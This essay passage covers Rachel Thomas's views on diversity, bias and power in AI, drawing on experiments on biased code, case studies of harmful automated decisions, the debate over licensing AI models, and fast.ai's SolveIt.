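The bias in the experiment's data was in who appeared in it. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the plan for the experiment, called the data a "dataset of convenience" with a realistic selection bias against women. If such a dataset leaves out many of the women who are good at math, a program trained on it will underestimate women's math ability in general, even if the programmer doesn't.

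Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from its effect on the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who showed little unconscious bias about gender and careers on a psychological test wrote less biased code.

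This result is evidence against the simplest version of Thomas's claim, that software will be less biased if more women and people of color write it. The evidence is stronger for women, who made up 29% of the engineers, or well over 100 people, than for Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5%. That is around 20 people across four conditions, too few to rule out a fairly large difference.

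Training had mixed effects. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less scattered rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias. But most engineers who received it did not follow its advice, and that group's programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. This somewhat supports fast.ai's belief in teaching, though the engineers who understood the paper may have been better engineers to begin with.

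### Why mixed pairs were more accurate

The experiment did find an advantage in combining people from different groups. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially when they were the same gender. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman therefore improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men.

The reason is a standard piece of statistics. Suppose two predictors are equally good, and each one's errors have variance s², a measure of how widely they scatter. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The sum of the two errors has variance s² + s² + 2rs². Averaging halves the sum, which divides its variance by four:

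variance of the average = s²(1 + r)/2

When two predictors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has a variance of 0.9s², only slightly below the s² of one predictor alone. At a correlation of 0.4, the variance falls to 0.7s². Averaging more predictors with a correlation of 0.8 can't bring the variance that low, because it never falls below rs², where r is the correlation, or 0.8s² in this case.

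A bias that both predictors share is another matter. Say that each one's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that s² is 100, and that both rate women 5 points too low on average. The mean squared error for women is the variance plus the square of the bias:

| | One predictor | Two, r = 0.8 | Two, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Bias squared | 25 | 25 | 25 |
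| Mean squared error | 125 | 115 | 95 |

The mixed pair is more accurate, but it still rates women 5 points too low. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally. Averaging would reduce the bias only if one predictor were less biased than the other, and Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that engineers' bias differed by gender or ethnicity.

The accuracy matters because a wrong prediction can lose someone a job. But the engineers in this experiment worked alone, with no colleague who could look at the data and object to it, and the researchers combined the engineers' predictions afterwards. Most real teams build one model together.

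### What happens inside teams

People who work in diverse teams do report such objections. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), by de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, draws on 25 interviews with people from four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. A member of a sign language translation project said that having a deaf colleague "completely changed the way we worked". Another interviewee described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin, because standard models had failed to represent them. Interviewees also credited diversity with making colleagues more empathetic and fairness reviews more thorough.

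These accounts show how diversity could reduce bias, but interviews can't show whether it does or by how much. The researchers did not compare diverse teams with uniform ones doing the same work, and they did not count the biases left in the finished products. Interviewees could describe biases they caught, but not those everybody missed. Some were also predicting rather than describing experience, such as one who thought an all-white team might have nobody sensitive enough to notice racial bias.

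Participants' accounts may also have been too positive. Nobody mentioned conflict or tension, although earlier research on diverse software teams had found both. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledged that participants were not anonymous to them and may have given socially desirable answers. De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola's *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) reports that practitioners see a homogeneous team as one of six warning signs of bias, but it draws on the same four projects, so it adds little independent support.

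A newer experiment is closer to what Thomas had in mind. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) gave 27 pairs of software engineering students a list of 24 possible features for an AI system that would help a bank decide on loans. Some features were fair, some unfair and some neutral, but the students did not know which were which. Each pair spent about an hour discussing the list and rating each feature's priority from one to four.

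The 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQ rejected unfair features more consistently than the 14 pairs in which both students were heterosexual, and they made fewer mistakes about fairness. They talked more about inclusion and discrimination, while the other pairs were more concerned with practical goals. Both groups generally favored the fair features.

The difference is encouraging for Thomas, but 27 pairs is a small sample, and Magalhães and colleagues relied on descriptive statistics. They formed the pairs at random and asked about identity only afterwards. Of the several characteristics they recorded, they chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation because it split them almost evenly. The groups may have differed in other ways too. The task also told students to lower the priority of anything that seemed unfair, so it didn't test whether they would think to look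 for unfairness without being told, as someone must in an ordinary project.

### Who questions the task

The 2020 experiment tested who writes less biased code for a given assignment. Thomas's best reply is that it could not test who would question the assignment or choose another. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua fixed the task, the training data and the scoring in advance, as they had to in order to compare engineers fairly. Engineers therefore could not reject the dataset and collect a better one, or ask whether an employer should be predicting math ability from biographical details at all.

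The main finding slightly supports Thomas's position. If most bias comes from the data, the important decision is which data to use, and people make it. "Biased data" and "biased programmers" therefore overlap as explanations, because a dataset may be unrepresentative when the person who assembled it didn't notice who was missing.

Thomas has used car safety to make a similar point. Until 2011, US carmakers did not have to run crash tests with dummies modeled on women's bodies. A study of cars built between 1998 and 2008 found that women wearing seat belts were 47% more likely than men to be seriously injured in similar accidents. Any engineer, male or female, whose car did well with the male dummy would have met the standard. The mistake was in the standard itself, so a woman could have helped most by taking part in writing it.

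The reply leaves Thomas's claim plausible but unproven. Engineers often get their data and targets from a manager or client, and a junior employee who objects may change nothing. People outside a company can also find its mistakes, as the 2018 Gender Shades audit of commercial face-analysis software showed. That is a reason to teach the skills widely, even if the people who learn them never join the teams that build the products.

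A better test would give diverse and homogeneous teams the same loosely defined problem, let them choose their own data and goals, and have outsiders check their products for bias. It would still miss harms unrelated to unequal treatment. Thomas gave those harms more weight as she came to think that fairness was not enough.

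## From wider access to the concentration of power

Thomas had worried about inequality as well as bias since fast.ai's early years. When the interviewer in *Rachel Thomas* asked about workers who lose their jobs to automation, she said the subject "really scares me". She expected AI to concentrate wealth "into the hands of the few". She also thought founders of AI companies would get extremely rich, concentrating wealth further within one demographic group.

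If more kinds of people practice deep learning, more kinds of people might eventually found companies, but that would do little for a clerk who lost a job to a machine. Thomas already saw government as part of the answer for such workers. She favored a negative income tax, in which the government tops up the wages of people who can't live on what they earn.

### The Center for Applied Data Ethics

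In August 2019, Thomas became the founding director of the Center for Applied Data Ethics. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the charity of craigslist's founder, funded its first year with a $750,000 gift (University of San Francisco, 2019). In *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics*, Thomas (2019) listed bias, surveillance, disinformation, predictive policing without oversight and a lack of accountability for tech companies among the problems that alarmed her most.

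The center planned public seminars, research fellowships and a workshop on technology policy. The university also made a data ethics course compulsory for its master's students in data science. A free online version followed a year later. In *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course*, Thomas (2020) explained that the course used fast.ai's usual teaching method, starting with two current problems, disinformation and bias, before taking a broader view in the third lesson.

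A compulsory course reaches students who would never choose one, but Thomas had already recognized its main limitation at the launch, when she wrote that changes in individual behavior would not fix companies' incentives and called for laws not written by corporate lobbyists. The center continued after Thomas left and is now called the Center for AI & Data Ethics, according to the University of San Francisco's *Who we are*.

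### Decisions that nobody can change

Thomas gave a 20-minute talk on AI ethics in late 2021. In May 2023, after friends with no previous interest in the subject started asking her about chatbots, she published an edited transcript as *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power* (2023). She posted it on fast.ai's website that July as *AI and Power* (2023).

Thomas addressed how automated decisions centralize power by giving the institutions that use them more power over the people being judged. Researchers had paid more attention to explainability (having a computer give reasons for its output) and fairness (similar accuracy for different groups). Thomas thought both were important but insufficient.

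Thomas began with recourse, a working way for a person to get an automated decision changed. Tammy Dobbs, who needed help with basic tasks such as getting out of bed and getting breakfast, lost care after a US state introduced an algorithm to set health care benefits. By Thomas's account, a bug in the code had wrongly cut care for people with cerebral palsy. When Dobbs asked for an explanation, officials told her only that this was what the algorithm had determined. It took a lengthy court case to reveal the error, and a better explanation alone would not have restored her care.

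Thomas also cited a Human Rights Watch report on benefits systems in Europe. In France, an algorithm for food benefits made errors in at least 60,000 cases. One woman's case manager agreed she deserved the money but had no power to reinstate it. Thomas thought institutions often leave out ways to catch mistakes because they are automating to save money and people wrongly believe computers are perfectly accurate.

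Automation also lets institutions make many more decisions. Under a program called Robodebt, the Australian government told people that they had received too much in welfare and owed it money. This was often false, but contesting a debt took documents that most people didn't have. Thomas reported that the government went from issuing 20,000 debts a year, when staff did more of the work by hand, to 20,000 a week. If 5% of the debts were wrong under both systems, to use a hypothetical rate, the number of wrong debts would have risen from 1,000 to 52,000 a year, far more than an appeals office built for the old system could handle.

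Responsibility also gets harder to assign. The creator of the health care algorithm, who was earning royalties on it through a private company, told a journalist that it was not the company's job to offer an explanation, and blamed policymakers for the errors. Thomas pointed out that the policymakers could in turn blame whoever had implemented the software.

Her last mechanism was the feedback loop, in which a prediction helps create the outcome it predicts. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police start with 60 patrols in one and 40 in the other, and record crimes in proportion to patrols. A model trained on those records will estimate 50% more crime in the first district. The false gap will persist if the police assign patrols in proportion to the estimates, and grow if they send extra patrols to whichever district has the higher estimate.

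When Thomas taught this material, people often objected that humans are biased and make mistakes too. She answered that an automated system can repeat the same error at massive scale, with nobody able to correct it. This is a good reason to treat automated systems differently from humans, but she chose cases where automation had gone badly and did not compare them with error rates under human staff. Her cases can help an agency decide what to check before it automates, but they don't show how often automation makes things worse.

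Neither of the two main cases depended on deep learning. Robodebt relied on averaging people's annual income, and an ordinary software bug cut care for people like Dobbs. Teaching more people to train neural networks would not have helped the victims, who already knew something was wrong.

### Harm from systems that work

Some systems do harm even when they are accurate. Thomas approached this through Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji audited face-analysis products from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. IBM's product was 99.7% accurate on light-skinned men but 65% accurate on dark-skinned women, an error rate more than 100 times as high.

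Thomas agreed that the training data needed fixing but thought this was only part of the problem, whereas some people concluded that companies just needed more photographs of dark-skinned women. Police in several US cities had used face recognition to identify Black people protesting against police racism. Thomas considered this unethical whether or not the technology worked, because a mistake could lead to the arrest of the wrong person and a correct match threatened the protester's civil rights. She quoted Gebru, who wanted people to ask "whether a task should exist in the first place", who would deploy it and on whom.

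Many people would accept some police use of face recognition, for instance to find someone who committed a serious assault at a protest. Better accuracy can't resolve the disagreement over such uses, which is about what powers the police should have.

### Remedies for the people affected

Thomas argued that the people most affected by a system often notice its problems first but have no effective way to raise the alarm. She cited Myanmar, where people warned Facebook's executives beginning in 2013 that others were using the platform to incite violence against an ethnic minority. At the start of 2015 the company had two contractors who spoke Burmese, and it hired only two more that year. In 2018 the United Nations found that Facebook had played a "determining role" in the genocide.

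She proposed five steps:

- Have ways to identify, report and fix errors quickly.
- Offer appeals that are timely and meaningful.
- Consult people whom designers often overlook, and not just as a token.
- Design for contestability, which means building ways to question and dispute results into a system from the start.
- Hire, keep and promote a more diverse staff, including by nationality and language.

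Only the last of these is about who builds the technology, the focus of her 2017 argument. The others give the people affected more influence, whether or not they can code. For consultation, she recommended the University of Washington's *Diverse Voices* guide, which explains how to assemble panels of people such as former prisoners or non-drivers.

The list's weakness is that institutions would have to adopt it voluntarily, and the ones Thomas criticized had little reason to. She noted that Facebook rapidly hired more than a thousand content moderators in Germany to avoid a fine. This suggests that companies respond more readily to penalties than to warnings, which supports her earlier call for laws more than it supports voluntary steps.

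### Howard's case against licensing

fast.ai had set out to counter a different problem, the concentration of AI development, in which a few companies and people hold the skills, computing power and money to build leading AI. The two problems can occur separately. A welfare agency can run a harmful system on free software, while a company with a near monopoly could still offer excellent appeals. Wider access to AI might weaken the monopoly and also make the agency's system cheaper to build.

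Howard wrote about the concentration of development in July 2023. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of licensing their development. He argued as follows:

1. A model that can do almost anything is like a computer, in that nobody can guarantee people won't use it for harm.
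2. A government that insists on such a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People inside the companies keep full access, which gives them far more power than everyone else and helps them build the next model faster.
4. Rivals then have a strong incentive to steal a model or train their own, so it spreads to the rich and the unscrupulous anyway.
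5. Licensing makes it harder for newcomers to compete, and gives enormous power to an undemocratic board.

Howard preferred regulating how people use AI. He favored liability for those who cause harm, rules for high-risk applications, and disclosure and safety checks when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. This fits with the laws Thomas wanted in 2019, but the argument against licensing was Howard's.

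One objection is that open access also helps people who want to do harm. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) gave the example of AI tools for drug discovery. Fairly few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would benefit greatly from having one, but others could easily use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. They suggested that a few approved users could run such a tool and make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

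Howard accepted that there would be "Bad Guys", but replied that most people are not bad, and that society is safer if all its experts can use the best models to find and counter threats. He also wanted to secure the things an attacker would need. If criminals could make a dangerous pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he argued, securing every printer would be a big job, but smaller than restricting all the world's computers.

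Howard's reply works better for some threats than others. When a defender finds a flaw in a program, its makers can often send a fix to millions of computers within days. No comparably quick fix exists for a new toxin, so a single attacker could do great damage even if nearly everyone else had good intentions. Howard had stronger grounds for doubting that companies could keep models secret. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked a week later, as Seger and colleagues noted.

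Some of Howard's other assumptions no longer hold up well. He put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, and thought hundreds of companies could afford even $1.3 billion. The leading companies now spend billions of dollars a year on developing models, which keeps most others out whether or not a license is required. He also argued that regulation could wait, citing an analysis that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. After three more years of rapid progress, that estimate looks much too confident.

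### Access and control

Seger and colleagues also questioned the word "democratizing" itself. They found that people used it for four different goals:

- **Use:** more people can use AI.
- **Development:** more people can help design and build it.
- **Profits:** more people share in the money it makes.
- **Governance:** more people influence decisions about the other three.

fast.ai's definition, enabling people of any background to build models, is about development. Thomas's negative income tax would spread some of the wealth, and her panels and appeals would give affected people a little more say. Free courses do neither directly. Someone can complete every fast.ai lesson and still have no influence over whether the local police buy face recognition.

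Seger and colleagues argued that governance should come first, because the public might reasonably decide to restrict access to a dangerous tool. Releasing a model openly is also a decision that one company makes for everyone. They pointed to Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, who defended the release of his company's image generator by warning against control of AI by a "centralised, unelected entity". He did not discuss who should make such decisions. Seger and colleagues preferred the term "broad accessibility" for simply making AI available to everyone.

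Seger and colleagues acknowledged that public decision-making has its own problems. People who volunteer for consultations may not represent everyone else, and national laws apply only within a country's borders. Howard's fear that established companies could come to control a licensing board is also reasonable.

In 2023 David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker criticized claims about "open" AI in their paper *Open (For Business)*. The policy group Open Future agreed in its response, *AI and the Commons* (2024), that openness alone is not a "magic bullet" and called for investment in public digital infrastructure. Whittaker had argued in 2021, in an article quoted in *AI Infrastructure* (2025), that the past decade's advances came mainly from data and computing held by a few large companies, not from scientific breakthroughs.

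fast.ai's results in the 2018 speed contest showed that that understates what better methods can do. But the machines fast.ai rented belonged to Amazon, and its library runs on PyTorch, which Facebook originally developed. fast.ai's students could use both but had no say in what Amazon charged.

### Leaving AI and coming back

Thomas had left AI by the time she published the talk. In *I was an AI researcher. Now, I am an immunology student* (2023), she explained that immunology had captivated her. She had taken seven online courses and made more than 2,000 flashcards before starting a master's degree. She hoped eventually to apply machine learning to immunology, but thought it dangerous for practitioners to work in a field they knew only superficially, unless they worked closely with domain experts throughout. She was now a practitioner learning a new domain, the reverse of fast.ai's effort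 to turn domain experts into practitioners.

Three years later, Thomas (2026) gave a less cheerful reason in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup*, writing that she had burned out from pushing back against companies with far more money, power and reach. She recalled that fast.ai had tried to counter the concentration of power by bringing in people with unlikely backgrounds, but wrote that the few billionaires who ran the top AI companies now held "more power than ever before". She was also disappointed that companies often treated AI ethics as marketing.

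Thomas gave no figures, but her judgment fits spending such as the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Spending measures what companies can build, but it is only an indirect measure of the power of the people who run them. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes ways large technology companies turn their resources into wider power, such as locking in customers and co-opting political processes.

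Thomas returned in 2025 because she still thought AI was useful beneath the hype and believed the biggest companies had made their vision of it seem like the only option. She joined Answer.AI, a company Howard had created with Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*. fast.ai had become part of Answer.AI in 2024. In *A New Chapter for fast.ai*, Howard (2024) explained that making AI accessible used to mean teaching people to train models, but chatbots had since let people use AI without knowing how training works. He saw a new obstacle in programs that people had generated with AI but could not fix or change.

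### SolveIt

Answer.AI's response, and Thomas's current one, is SolveIt, an online notebook with AI built in. It is named after *How to Solve It*, a 1945 book by the mathematician George Pólya, who divided problem-solving into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back at the result. Thomas objected that chatbots go straight from a request to a finished answer, so users skip the thinking they would need to judge it.

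Whitaker (2025), in *Launching Solveit, the antidote to AI fatigue*, demonstrated the method on a small puzzle that involved extracting and sorting a column of numbers. He split the text into lines, took the first number from each, and sorted them, checking the output after each step before combining the steps. A user who gets stuck can ask the AI for help with only that step. SolveIt doesn't run the AI's suggested code until the user chooses to.

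SolveIt users can also correct or delete mistakes in the AI's replies. A language model continues the text it is given, so a mistake early in a conversation makes later ones more likely, and arguing with the model leaves the mistake in place. The evidence that SolveIt helps people learn is mainly testimonials, many from experienced programmers who had chosen to take the course.

SolveIt gives more control to the person using AI, but it would not help someone like Dobbs, who never used the system that cut her care. SolveIt also relies partly on models from the companies whose power worries Thomas, and she said those companies might block smaller ones from building on their work.

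Unlike fast.ai's deep learning course, SolveIt is not free. The first course, *Solve It With Code*, cost $200 in late 2024. A year later the price was $500, which included the software until the end of 2025, with an optional subscription of $10 a month after that. In *How To Solve It With Code*, Howard pointed out that the last fast.ai course had cost ten times as much, presumably meaning the live version, since the recordings were free. He also said that Ries had persuaded him to share SolveIt by arguing that Answer.AI's charter as a public benefit company required it.

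By December 2026, Solveit had switched to charging for use and was offering free courses. An hour with one processor and four gigabytes of memory costs about 10 cents, and AI use costs 1.5 times what the model's provider charges. New users get $3 in credit, enough for about 29 hours without AI. But they have to add a payment card first, and a similar requirement at Amazon shut out some of fast.ai's early students in poorer countries.
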